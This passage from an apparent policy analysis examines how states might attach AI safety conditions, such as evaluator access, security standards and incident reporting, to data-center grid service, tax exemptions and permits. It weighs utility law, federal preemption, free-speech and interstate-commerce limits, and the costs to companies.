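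Utility law also bans *undue discrimination*, which means treating similar customers differently without a good reason. A factory and a house can pay different rates because they cost different amounts to serve. Suppose two campuses each draw one gigawatt from the same substation around the clock, but only one hosts a developer that gives evaluators a month with each new model. The utility's costs and the risk to the grid are the same for both. A commission that gave the other campus worse terms would have trouble justifying the difference under a statute about electricity.

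### Safety terms that could fit the existing purposes

The easiest term to defend concerns sudden changes in demand. Training can strain a grid because thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results, so demand on a large campus can rise or fall by many megawatts within seconds. Data centers can also disconnect themselves from the grid. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia caused about 1,500 megawatts of data centers to switch to backup power almost at once, leaving grid operators with a sudden surplus to manage.

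FERC's June orders already attach conditions to grid connection. According to White & Case, they direct transmission owners to require live measurements of demand, limits on how quickly demand changes, equipment that keeps a data center connected through brief disturbances, and a way to disconnect it remotely. These conditions protect the grid and do nothing about a dangerous model, but they show that regulators can make rules about what happens inside a data center when it affects other customers.

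Cybersecurity overlaps more with AI safety. A hacker who took over the software that assigns work to the chips could repeatedly stop and restart a gigawatt of demand, which might damage equipment or cause a blackout. A commission could therefore require the cloud company to restrict access to that software and to its power controls, test its defenses and report break-ins. Some of these measures would also make it harder to steal model weights, because a thief might use the same network or the same employee's password. But a commission would struggle to justify rules that protect only the weights, because copying them doesn't change the campus's demand for electricity.

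A state could also attach a disclosure requirement to grid connection. A utility needs to know whether a campus will train models or serve customers, because the two uses have different patterns of demand. It also has reason to ask who will use the computers, since the campus's ability to pay may depend on that company. In October 2026, PJM launched a registry of large users that utilities must fill in, according to Fox 32 Chicago. A state could have its utilities collect the AI developer's name as well and pass it to the agency that enforces its AI laws. This would be a modest gain, but the agency would know who trains models where.

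Evaluations for dangerous capabilities are much harder to justify as a condition of grid connection. A model good at hacking might help someone attack the power grid, which is a reliability problem, but the grid would be just as exposed if the developer trained the model elsewhere. The argument for attaching evaluations to a county permit fails for the same reason.

Another argument for the condition relies on the cost exception in *NAACP v. FPC*. If a model trained at the campus caused a disaster and a government shut the developer down, the campus might stop paying its electricity bills, leaving other customers to pay for unused power lines. A commission could take that risk seriously, but the obvious remedy would be a larger deposit, which protects customers whether the campus closes because of a disaster, a bankruptcy or a fall in demand for AI. Estimating the extra risk from an untested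 model would require the kind of speculation that Powell warned against.

### Michigan's power contracts

Michigan is an example of how much a commission can require while staying within its statute. In December 2025 the Michigan Public Service Commission approved contracts for DTE Electric to supply a 1,383-megawatt data-center campus in Saline Township, near Ann Arbor, less than two months after Oracle, OpenAI and the builder Related Digital announced the project. The commission's *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center with conditions* (2025) gives the terms.

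The customer must stay for at least 19 years and pay for at least 80% of its contracted power, or about 1,106 megawatts, even if it uses less. If it leaves early, it could owe up to ten years of those minimum payments. It also pays for 1,383 megawatts of energy storage. The commission added conditions requiring DTE to absorb any cost of serving the campus that it can't recover from the customer, and to cut off the campus before other customers in a power emergency.

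DTE had 30 days to accept the conditions or start again with a *contested case*, a slower proceeding in which other parties can present evidence. It had asked for quick approval, according to WVPE's *Michigan regulators approve Saline Twp data center request with conditions*, so the commission could offer speed in exchange for stricter terms. Safety advocates want the same kind of bargain. But every condition concerned electricity or its cost. The commission pointed out that it had no authority over the siting, construction or water use of data centers, so it would have a hard time claiming authority over what an AI model can do.

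Another problem is that the utility's customer may not be the AI developer. DTE signed the contracts with Green Chile Ventures, a subsidiary of Oracle, so a testing term would have bound that subsidiary and reached OpenAI only through Oracle's agreement with OpenAI.

Google's one-gigawatt campus in Van Buren Township went through a contested case. In October 2026 the commission approved 20-year contracts with the same 80% minimum and an exit payment that guarantees at least 15 years of minimum charges, according to Michigan Public. Google will also pay for up to 1,600 megawatts of renewable energy and 480 megawatts of batteries. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, had asked for a 90% minimum and a larger exit payment. She has since asked the commission to reconsider, because it would compare costs and benefits over the full 20 years and other customers could lose money in some of those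 years, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan AG challenges electricity contracts for Google's massive data center outside Detroit* (2026). An AI safety organization would start from a much weaker position than Nessel, who was arguing about household bills, the core of the commission's job, and still didn't get everything she wanted.

Advocates who want grid-related security terms should probably look to tariffs before individual contracts. The Michigan Public Service Commission reports that in November 2025 it approved tariff rules for all very large customers of another utility, Consumers Energy, including a 15-year minimum term and an exit fee. A security standard in such a tariff would cover every later campus in the utility's territory, and it would be easier to defend against a discrimination complaint because it would apply to all of them equally. The commission ordered DTE to propose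 its own large-customer tariff after the Saline decision.

### Texas and the UK covenant

Texas is the clearest example of a legislature rewriting the terms of connection. SB 6, signed in 2025, created the state's study fee and site-control rule for users above 75 megawatts. It also requires builders to disclose whether they are pursuing a similar request elsewhere in the state, and it requires new large users to be able to cut their demand when the grid operator is about to order blackouts. Texas has more freedom than most states to set the rules because most of it is on a grid that isn't among the six in FERC's June orders. The law wouldn't help an advocate much today, because it directs regulators to support business development, avoid stranded costs and keep the grid reliable. A testing term serves none of these purposes, though the legislature could add another.

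A proposed "covenant" in the UK comes closer to a safety condition in form. It would offer priority grid access to builders that meet public criteria, while other builders would keep their right to a connection. The criteria could include model evaluations, and a government body, the AI Security Institute, already tests frontier models. But a builder without a tenant couldn't promise much about evaluations, so the government would have to reserve the priority place until an AI developer signed up, or take it back if none did. Builders that had waited for years might also object to losing their place to a newcomer for reasons unrelated to electricity.

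American grid operators already offer faster service to some users. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in parts of the central United States, completes studies in 90 days for large users that pair with designated power plants. These users get priority because they help solve the problem that causes the queue. A developer that accepts evaluations brings no extra electricity, so a US regulator would need a law requiring it to reward such developers.

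### What a new law would have to authorize

A state law could fill the gap identified in *NAACP v. FPC*. It would first have to state that one purpose of the utility commission's review of very large data centers is to reduce severe risks from frontier models. Otherwise, a court could read the commission's new power narrowly or conclude that the commission had exceeded it.

The law should also address the two duties directly. It could allow a utility to delay or refuse new service to a data center above 100 megawatts when a developer training frontier models there hasn't met the safety terms, and specify that doing so isn't undue discrimination. If the legislature didn't want to weaken the duty to serve, it could limit the rule to faster service, as in the UK proposal.

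The commission should leave judging the models to another body. It could ask for a certificate from the state's AI office, much as New York's environmental department could under a new permit law. This would address Burger's concern about two agencies regulating the same subject.

The timing of the condition matters because the builder may have no tenant when it applies, and the utility may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on upgrades by the time the site is energized. The law could require the builder to accept the condition when it signs the service contract, and require the certificate before any frontier training begins. The minimum payments and exit fee should still apply if the developer refuses, so that other customers don't pay for its decision. Cutting off power to a campus that is already running is a harder problem and a matter for enforcement.

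A state would be safest attaching the condition to retail service. FERC has said that states will continue to regulate the specific terms of retail sales to large users. If a state tried to change how a regional grid operator studies the campus, it would be acting in an area where FERC claimed authority in June. Congress could authorize state conditions in that area by amending the Federal Power Act. Even a condition on retail service could conflict with a federal law that displaced state rules on AI.

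### Campuses with their own power

A campus that generates all its electricity and has no grid connection avoids this condition almost entirely, because its owner needs no interconnection study or contract with the utility.

Many campuses with their own power plants will still want the grid as a backup, and FERC's rules cover those campuses. In PJM, they can reserve a limited amount of grid power or accept service that the grid operator may interrupt, according to the National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026). FERC also wants campuses beside power plants to help pay for keeping the grid stable, even when they draw no power from it. A state commission's power over these campuses may depend on whether they buy electricity at retail from a utility, which varies with the arrangement and state law.

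A strict condition on grid service would give builders another reason to power their data centers off the grid. A gigawatt facility would usually need gas turbines to do this, and the turbines would need air permits. To keep builders from avoiding the condition this way, a legislature could attach the same safety terms to both the grid service contract and the air permit.

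## Limits on every lever: federal preemption, free speech and interstate commerce

A legislature can fix most defects in a permit or utility condition by giving its agencies more power. It can't let them override federal law, so a company can raise the same federal objections to a safety condition whichever lever the state used. The most serious is *preemption*, the displacement of state or local law by higher law. As of early December 2026, no federal statute displaces state rules on frontier models, but a House bill would have blocked access for evaluators, the most valuable term in the request for the one-gigawatt campus. Free speech is a real obstacle to terms that require a developer to publish its views. The interstate commerce objection is weaker.

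### The December 2025 order

President Trump threatened states with lawsuits and funding cuts over certain AI laws in Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list would lose part of their federal broadband funding. Agencies would also consider making other grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce such laws. A state that added a safety condition to its tax exemption might therefore put unrelated grants at risk.

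Neither threat changes state law by itself. Congress displaced state rules on airline prices by passing a statute, whereas the task force has to persuade a court, as Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains. A first ruling was still awaited in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Commerce Department missed its March deadline for the list and still hadn't published it late that month, according to *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026). The Justice Department is now folding the task force into a new one that coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*. It isn't clear how much effort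 the new task force will put into suing states.

The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state laws, but the deadline runs from the publication of the Commerce Department's list. It asked the Federal Trade Commission to address state laws that make models alter truthful outputs, which a term that only requires testing doesn't make them do. In July 2026, the FTC argued in a proposed statement that federal law implicitly overrides laws like Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination where the two conflict.

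Advocates of a safety condition could cite one exception in the order. It told White House advisers to draft legislation overriding state AI laws, but not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure," apart from general permitting reforms. The exception limits only what the advisers may propose to Congress. It doesn't stop the Justice Department from suing over a data-center condition, or other departments from withholding grants because of one. Trump complained at the signing about companies needing "50 different approvals from 50 different states," according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026), so his administration may not defend the exception very firmly.

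### Infrastructure policy or AI regulation?

The advisers' March 2026 recommendations would let states keep their zoning authority, as Crossan and colleagues report, but would limit states' power to regulate model development, which the recommendations treat as inherently interstate. ZwillGen's *White House AI Policy Framework* (2026) notes that the protected zoning power covers where AI infrastructure goes.

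Under that division, a rule about fences and guards at the one-gigawatt campus is infrastructure policy, but a duty to let evaluators test a model before release is AI regulation, even if the legislature puts it in a data-center tax statute. A court would probably be reluctant to read the December order's exception for laws "relating to" data centers as protecting any condition on a data center's tax exemption, though advocates could argue that it does. On that reading, a state could regulate any part of an AI developer's business by mentioning the building where the developer rents computers.

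The main bill in Congress would make that argument useless, because it has no exception for data centers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states and local governments from adopting or enforcing any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that imposes new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits and evaluations, or incident reports. The part on evaluations expressly mentions duties to give outsiders access to a model. Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the clause as aimed at laws like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

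States could still apply general laws that don't target AI developers and set terms for the AI systems their own agencies buy. Neither exception covers a tax exemption for chips that private companies buy.

Much would depend on which company has the duty. The bill defines an AI developer as a company that builds, trains or owns a model. At the one-gigawatt campus, the cloud company would usually fall outside that definition, so a state could probably require it to meet a security standard, hire a security auditor and report thefts of model weights. At Google's campus in Van Buren Township, the same company may run the computers and train the models, which would put the reporting and audit terms at risk of preemption. The security standard might still be allowed there, since it doesn't fall within any of the three areas.

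The month of access for evaluators would be much harder to defend. The model clause is meant to make the developer open its model to testing, and the bill's words "other requirement" are broad enough for a court to treat it as a requirement on the developer. A state could argue that the clause binds only the cloud company, which may not supply computing unless its customer agrees to testing.

In return, the bill would require large developers to follow a published safety framework, undergo annual audits and report any unauthorized access to model weights, even if no one had been hurt. The largest developers would have to let a federally licensed reviewer see their records at any time. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the training or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Advocates might sensibly give up a condition on one campus in exchange for duties that apply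 at every campus, although the sponsor's summary mentions no fixed testing period before release.

### The bill's prospects

Congress has repeatedly considered overriding state AI laws but hasn't done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft proposed three years of preemption (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would override state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk (Mondaq, *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*). That wording would threaten even a security standard if the standard applied to a developer.

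Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, and Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. She may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Under that version, a state's month of access could survive as a stronger protection, though someone would have to decide what counts as stronger. Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto by Trump.

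Even politicians who defend state AI laws might not defend this condition, because they would leave national risks, such as those from a dangerous frontier model, to the federal government. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who opposes broad preemption, would leave it catastrophic risks that cross state lines, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The National Governors Association took a similar position in November, that Washington should oversee national and international risks and states should govern the use of AI in areas they already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

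A 20-year tax agreement will outlast several Congresses, so its drafters should plan for the possibility of losing its safety terms. If Congress overrode those terms in the third year, the cloud company might keep its exemption for another 17 years and owe nothing in return. The agreement could require the two sides to renegotiate the exemption if the safety terms become unenforceable. The company's lenders would dislike that requirement, and the company could argue that it is just another way to pressure the developer.

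### When a condition counts as regulation

A court may treat a condition on a sales tax exemption as regulation, even though a company that dislikes the terms can pay the tax like everyone else. The Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986). Wisconsin had a policy of refusing to buy, for three years, from any company that had broken federal labor law three times within five years. The Court unanimously rejected the state's claim that it was only choosing its suppliers. It treated the policy as regulation and struck it down, because federal law already set the penalties for those violations and Wisconsin was using its purchases to add another.

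In *Boston Harbor* (1993), by contrast, the Court unanimously allowed a Massachusetts agency to require contractors to accept an agreement with construction unions that included a promise not to strike. The agency was managing its own project, a harbor cleanup expected to cost $6.1 billion, and a private owner with as much at stake might have asked for the same promise.

A federal appeals court later turned the difference into roughly two questions:

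- Is the government looking after its own interest in something it buys, sells or owns, as a private company in its position would?
- Is the term narrow enough to show that the government is solving a problem with that particular deal, and not promoting a general policy?

The answer to both questions was yes for Massachusetts and no for Wisconsin. Both cases concerned labor law, where federal preemption is unusually broad, but federal law can override state law in other areas too. In 2000 the Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state purchases from companies doing business in Burma, because it interfered with federal sanctions.

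A tax incentive does badly on the first question. In *Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison* (1997), Maine gave charities a property-tax exemption but largely denied it to those that mainly served people from out of state. A summer camp that drew about 95% of its campers from other states sued. The town argued that Maine was in effect buying charitable services for its own residents. The Court disagreed by 5 to 4, partly because a tax exemption isn't the kind of direct involvement in a market that lets a state be treated as an ordinary buyer. The case was about interstate commerce, but a court would probably reason the same way about preemption, since no private company can exempt anyone from tax.

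Federal law can also preempt conditions on permits and utility orders. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that Los Angeles couldn't require a taxi company to settle a strike to get its franchise renewed, because federal labor law left that dispute to the company and its workers.

A lease of public land comes closest to *Boston Harbor*. If the state owned the land under the one-gigawatt campus, it could require guards and secure networks, because a break-in could damage its property. It would have more trouble justifying, as a landlord, a requirement about how its tenant's customer tests software. Alaska once sold state-owned timber on condition that the buyer process the logs in Alaska. In *South-Central Timber v. Wunnicke* (1984), a challenge to that condition, four justices said that a state can set terms for its own sale but can't use them to control what happens in a later market. The release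 of an AI model is at least two deals removed from the lease.

A state also can't count on avoiding the problem by putting the duty on the cloud company. The Port of Los Angeles made trucking companies sign agreements with terms on parking and signs, and it was a crime for a terminal operator to let in a truck from a company that hadn't signed. In 2013 the Court unanimously treated those terms as regulation, even though the port owned the land. The model clause has a similar structure, because the cloud company must turn away developers that won't sign. But the Court relied heavily on the criminal penalty, which exposed terminal operators to jail, whereas a cloud company that breaks the clause loses a tax exemption.

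These cases matter only if a federal law already covers the subject. Congress has not passed one on frontier models, so a safety condition currently has little federal law to conflict with.

### Free speech and the published framework

The First Amendment limits the conditions affecting speech that governments can attach to their money. The leading recent case is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013). Congress had offered money to groups fighting AIDS abroad only if they adopted a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups feared this would make it harder to work with prostitutes, who were at high risk of infection. The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 2 for the groups. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government may decide which activities it pays for but may not use the money to control speech outside the program. The requirement did so because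 a group that adopted the policy couldn't stay neutral even in its privately funded work.

The limit also applies to tax exemptions. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the Court ruled against California for denying a property-tax exemption to veterans who refused to declare that they did not advocate overthrowing the government.

Suppose a state exempted the chips at the one-gigawatt campus only if the AI developer published a safety framework covering all its models. The state would be subsidizing equipment at one site, but the framework would also cover models that the developer trained in other states without any subsidy, so much of the required speech would fall outside the program. The state could reply that a framework describes business practices and isn't a pledge of belief. That distinction is fair, but how much it helps the state depends on what the framework has to contain.

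Courts generally let governments require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell. The date an evaluator got access to a model is such a fact, but a developer's account of which capabilities it would consider catastrophic is closer to an opinion.

The federal appeals court that covers California has been strict about laws that compel companies to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it found that the state had probably violated the First Amendment by making social-media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism, because this forced them to reveal their opinions on contested issues. A few weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it had objected to a duty to assess whether online services might expose children to harmful material. Those assessments went only to the government, so a requirement to submit a safety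 framework may violate the First Amendment even if the framework is kept confidential.

An AI developer could cite both decisions, but they aren't a perfect fit, because whether a model should help someone make nerve gas is much less disputed than the political question of what counts as hate speech. Two other appeals courts have also been more tolerant of disclosure duties. In 2022, they upheld most of those in Texas and Florida laws on social media, but the Supreme Court set both rulings aside in 2024 without settling how far such duties can go.

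In April 2026 xAI sued Colorado over its algorithmic discrimination law, arguing that the law's disclosure duties are compelled speech, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*. The Justice Department joined the suit with a separate equal protection claim. Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled, Broadband Breakfast reports. The December order directs the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may unconstitutionally compel AI developers to disclose information, so a framework condition could also draw federal attention.

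The model clause is also weak here because it requires the developer to "publish a response" to the evaluator's findings, which means stating publicly whether a danger is real or acceptable. The requirement is closer to the subsidized activity than a company-wide framework is, because it covers only models trained at least partly at the campus, but it still compels an opinion. A safer version would make the developer wait for the findings and let the evaluator publish a summary with trade secrets removed. The developer could then choose whether to respond, and most would probably want to.

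Timing can matter as much as the merits. xAI also sued over a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make nude images of real people. A court refused in September 2026 to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. A cloud company fighting the loss of a tax exemption would probably have to start in state court, because a 1937 federal law generally prevents companies, though not the Justice Department, from asking federal courts to block state taxes.

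### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states, and courts have long inferred that states may not unduly interfere with that commerce even when Congress has not legislated. According to the December order, some state AI laws regulate beyond state borders. xAI made the same complaint about Colorado's law, which covered any AI system that affected even one resident.

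*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) weakened this objection considerably. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in spaces too small to turn around in. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork and produce very little, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The farmers argued that the law was invalid because its main practical effect was to control farming in other states. All nine justices rejected a general rule against laws with such effects. They said the main question is whether a state discriminates against businesses from other states.

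A safety condition has a smaller effect outside the state than California's pork law does. It applies only to developers that choose to train at the one-gigawatt campus, and a developer that trains elsewhere can still sell its models to the state's residents.

Under a second test, a court can strike down an evenhanded law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs its local benefits. The justices disagreed in *Ross* about how to apply this test, but most of them kept it. A developer could argue that almost none of the benefit of testing is local, because a dangerous model threatens people everywhere. The state could answer that a month's delay for a few models is a small burden, and that its own residents are among the people at risk.

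The model clause would be easier to defend if it set a minimum share of training, because it would then leave out models trained almost entirely in other states. A condition requiring a developer to meet the same security standard at all its data centers would be harder to defend.

A state is most likely to lose an interstate commerce challenge if it favors its own businesses. If New York accepted only test results from private evaluators based in New York, an evaluator in California would have a strong case. In 1994 the Supreme Court struck down a rule in Clarkstown, New York, that sent all local waste through one private transfer station, because it shut out competitors from elsewhere. The Court later allowed a similar rule that favored publicly owned plants, so courts might be more lenient if New York favored its own center at Binghamton University. A state should still approve qualified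 evaluators wherever they are based.

The table compares the six conditions. It assumes that the legislature has clearly authorized each condition, which would deal with the main objections from zoning and utility law. The preemption column is based on the FRONTIER Act as introduced. Without such a law, the preemption objections mostly disappear, and under Trahan's rewrite the stronger state terms could survive.

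| Condition | Preemption under the FRONTIER Act | Free speech | Interstate commerce | Can narrow drafting meet the objections? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site security | Probably none | Weak | Weak | Yes, by covering only the campus |
| Incident reporting | Strong if the developer must report | Weak for factual reports | Weak | Mostly, by having a separate cloud company report thefts at the campus |
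| Published safety framework | Strong | Strong, especially if it covers all models | Moderate if it covers models trained elsewhere | Not preemption, and speech only in part |
| Outside audit | Strong if it covers the developer | Weak if findings go to the state | Weak if out-of-state auditors qualify | Mostly, by auditing a separate cloud company's security |
| Access for evaluators before release | Strong | Weak for access, moderate for a published response | Weak to moderate, depending on the share of training at the campus | Speech and commerce, but probably not preemption |
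| Duty to stop training | Uncertain, because it could conflict with federal emergency orders | Weak | Moderate if it applies at other sites | Commerce, by covering only the campus, but the developer could then train elsewhere |

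## What the conditions are worth to companies, and how companies resist

Even a lawful condition works only if companies accept it. By rough estimates, the cloud company at the one-gigawatt campus could afford audits, outside testing and better security in return for a tax exemption worth about $2.4 billion. But testing that delayed every new model by more than about a week would probably cost the AI developer more than the exemption saved. A state that could also supply electricity months earlier could ask for more.

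### A simple bargaining rule

A company will accept a condition if complying with it costs less than the approval is worth and less than going elsewhere. The smaller of those two amounts is the most that a state can require a company to spend on conditions.

Suppose the exemption is worth $2.4 billion, but a neighboring state offers the same exemption at a similar site and the company could move there for $300 million. A condition that costs $500 million would drive it away, even though the exemption is worth almost five times as much.

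If a safety condition is attached to a permit, a company that refuses it loses the whole site, so the company will accept the condition only if complying costs less than going elsewhere. Going elsewhere costs little while the company has only an option to buy the land. It costs more once the company has paid for grid studies and foundations, but by then officials have usually granted most of the approvals.

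The rule is easiest to apply when the same company runs the data center and develops the AI models. At the one-gigawatt campus, the cloud company would save the tax but the AI developer would have to open its models to testing, so the cloud company would need to share the savings, probably by charging the developer less. Companies also worry about precedent, because a condition that costs little in one state would cost much more if twenty other states copied it and each required its own test.

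### The numbers for the one-gigawatt campus

A sales-tax exemption on equipment can save a company about $2.4 billion per gigawatt of data-center capacity, at the 6.25% rate that Illinois and Texas charge. That is nearly $500 million a year if the chips last five years. Rates of 5% to 7% are common. The estimate uses Brookfield's plans for Paducah, which imply about $39 billion of equipment per gigawatt. OpenAI's figures imply a similar amount. Its Stargate program, a group of US campuses planned with Oracle and SoftBank, was expected to cost $500 billion for 10 gigawatts, and the first 7 gigawatts or so accounted for over $400 billion, according to OpenAI (2025). If equipment makes up 70% of the total, as at Paducah, it costs $35 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt.

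The cost per gigawatt depends heavily on whether the chips are included. TechRadar puts the price of OpenAI's 3.2-gigawatt campus in Georgia at $30 billion. That is only about $9 billion per gigawatt, so that price probably excludes most of the chips.

Getting power a month earlier can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars per gigawatt to a cloud company. In July 2025 Oracle agreed to develop up to 4.5 gigawatts of data-center capacity for OpenAI in a deal worth more than $300 billion over five years, or about $1.1 billion per gigawatt each month. If power arrives late, a company that postpones buying the chips avoids about $650 million a month in wear on them and $100 million for electricity and buildings, so it loses roughly $350 million. The loss is closer to the full $1.1 billion if the chips are already in the building.

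The compliance costs here are assumptions. An annual audit might cost $1 million to $5 million, and outside testing of three models a year might cost $5 million to $20 million. Better security could cost much more, about $40 million to $195 million a year if it added 0.1% to 0.5% of the equipment's value annually. Protection against the best state-backed hackers could exceed that range, though a careful company would pay for some of it anyway.

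Delaying a new model by a month would cost a developer $500 million to $1 billion in revenue if it earned $5 billion a month and each new model raised that by 10% to 20%. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI pledges to pay full power costs for data centres*. A developer spending on that scale needs billions of dollars in revenue every month.

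| | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Tax exemption for one set of equipment | $35–40 billion × 5–7% | $1.8–2.8 billion every five years |
| Power six months earlier | $350 million–$1.1 billion a month × 6 | $2.1–6.7 billion, once |
| Audits, testing and security | Assumed costs | $45–220 million a year |
| A month's delay for each of three models a year | $500 million–$1 billion × 3 | $1.5–3 billion a year |

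Even the highest estimate of compliance costs, $1.1 billion over five years, is less than the lowest estimate of the exemption's value. That comparison changes if the conditions also delay models. If compliance costs $100 million a year, about $390 million of the yearly tax saving remains, enough to offset between four and eight days of delay for each of three models. Getting power six months earlier could offset month-long delays for between eight months and four and a half years.

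So the result depends mostly on how long testing delays a release. The model clause gives evaluators 30 days, but developers already spend time testing their models and preparing to release them. Outside evaluators who work during that period may add only a few days, though they add the full 30 if the developer would otherwise have released the model immediately. Advocates can make the condition much cheaper for developers by letting evaluators start on a nearly finished version.

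The developer could also avoid the condition without moving the campus. The model clause covers only training, so the developer could train its frontier models elsewhere and use this campus to serve customers. The cloud company would still keep its exemption. OpenAI was training frontier systems in Abilene, Texas, by January 2026 and had other sites under development in four states, according to its *Stargate Community* (2026). A condition on one campus has the most influence on a developer that has few other places to train or badly needs the newest chips.

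### Do incentives decide where companies build?

If companies choose sites mainly for reasons other than a state's exemption, the state can add terms to it without losing many projects. Timothy Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, reviewed 30 studies in *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (2018). He concluded that typical incentives probably persuade between 2% and 25% of the companies that receive them to choose the place offering them, and that the rest would have made the same choice anyway.

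By contrast, Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that 90% of the data-center investment by companies using the state's exemption would not have come to Virginia without it.

Both findings can be right. Bartik's range covers all kinds of business, and most businesses spend a larger share of their money on workers and a smaller share on taxable equipment than data centers do. At the one-gigawatt campus, the exemption would save more than 4% of the total construction and equipment cost. Because 36 states offer similar exemptions, a state without one could easily lose the project to a neighbor. The exemptions could therefore strongly affect which state gets a campus without much changing how many companies build.

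Virginia's estimate also predates the power shortage. Today a builder might pay the full sales tax to get a site that can open a year earlier. By the estimates above, opening a year earlier is worth about $4 billion to $13 billion to the cloud company. In an October 2025 letter to the White House, OpenAI (2025) called state-by-state processes one of the biggest barriers to building the energy infrastructure that AI needs.

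OpenAI's agreement with Georgia Power lets the utility cut supply to the company's planned campus in Effingham County, Georgia, by up to 1,000 megawatts when demand is high, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δεσμεύεται για διαφάνεια στα νέα data centers της* (2026). If this is the 3.2-gigawatt campus, that is almost a third of its power. A company that accepts such a restriction might also accept a safety condition in return for faster power. But a state would need a new law to trade faster power for model testing.

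### Competition between states

States weaken their own demands by bidding against one another. In *AI Boom Should Prompt States to Rein in Data Center Tax Losses* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), the tax lawyer Andrew Leahey described a contest to give away the most money with the least oversight. Texas's projected losses from its data-center tax exemption rose from $157 million to over $1 billion in less than two years, and nearly half of Virginia's spending on economic-development incentives now goes to data centers.

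Large companies can choose among many offers. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank reviewed more than 300 proposals from over 30 states before announcing five Stargate sites in September 2025. A state that added a safety condition would have needed to offer something its rivals couldn't, such as available power or land with the right zoning. It could have asked for no more than that advantage was worth to the companies.

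If several states demanded the same terms, a company would have to meet them wherever it built, so no state would lose the project by asking. The group would need to include only the states that could supply a gigawatt soon, because a state with no spare power isn't much of a rival. But one holdout with plenty of power could still attract most of the projects.

Joint action could also reduce companies' costs. If ten states accepted the same evaluator's work, a developer could satisfy all ten by giving that evaluator access to each model once. The tests would then add little cost for each additional campus, though the cloud company would still have to secure every site.

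States can act together without a formal agreement. Each could pass the same law and specify that it takes effect once, say, five other states have passed it. A formal agreement sometimes requires Congress's consent, which would be hard to get while Congress is considering bills to override state AI laws. In a modest precedent for cooperation, Missouri and Kansas agreed in 2019 to stop paying companies to move across their border within the Kansas City area. That truce involved only two states, and both had wasted money on the same businesses for years. A safety agreement would be much harder to negotiate because it would ask states to risk losing new investment for a benefit shared with the whole country.

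A federal condition would remove the competition between states, though a developer could still train models abroad. The Commerce Department could also take the smaller step of publishing a standard clause for any state to use. Companies would then face fewer versions of the requirement, and a governor could point out that the state had not invented it.

### How opposition has changed the bargaining

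Local opposition raises both amounts in the bargaining rule. It makes approvals scarcer and therefore more valuable, and a company that threatens to leave may meet the same opposition in the next county.

The best-known figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs. In 2025, opponents blocked or stalled at least 48 projects worth $156 billion (Fortune, 2026). In the first quarter of 2026, they blocked or delayed at least 75, worth about $130 billion (Data Center Watch, *Q1 2026*, 2026). The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 (later Fortune article, 2026).

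Bass reports that opposition disrupted at least 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter. That was down 40% from the first quarter, but still almost four times the quarterly average for 2025. The fall doesn't necessarily mean that opposition had weakened, because builders may have started avoiding hostile towns or had fewer projects awaiting local board decisions that quarter. The counts also mix delays with cancellations, and a three-month delay gives a town much less leverage than a cancellation.

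Opponents often lose, too. Fortune reports that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center and that construction began weeks later. The project is the OpenAI and Oracle campus whose power contracts Michigan's regulators approved.

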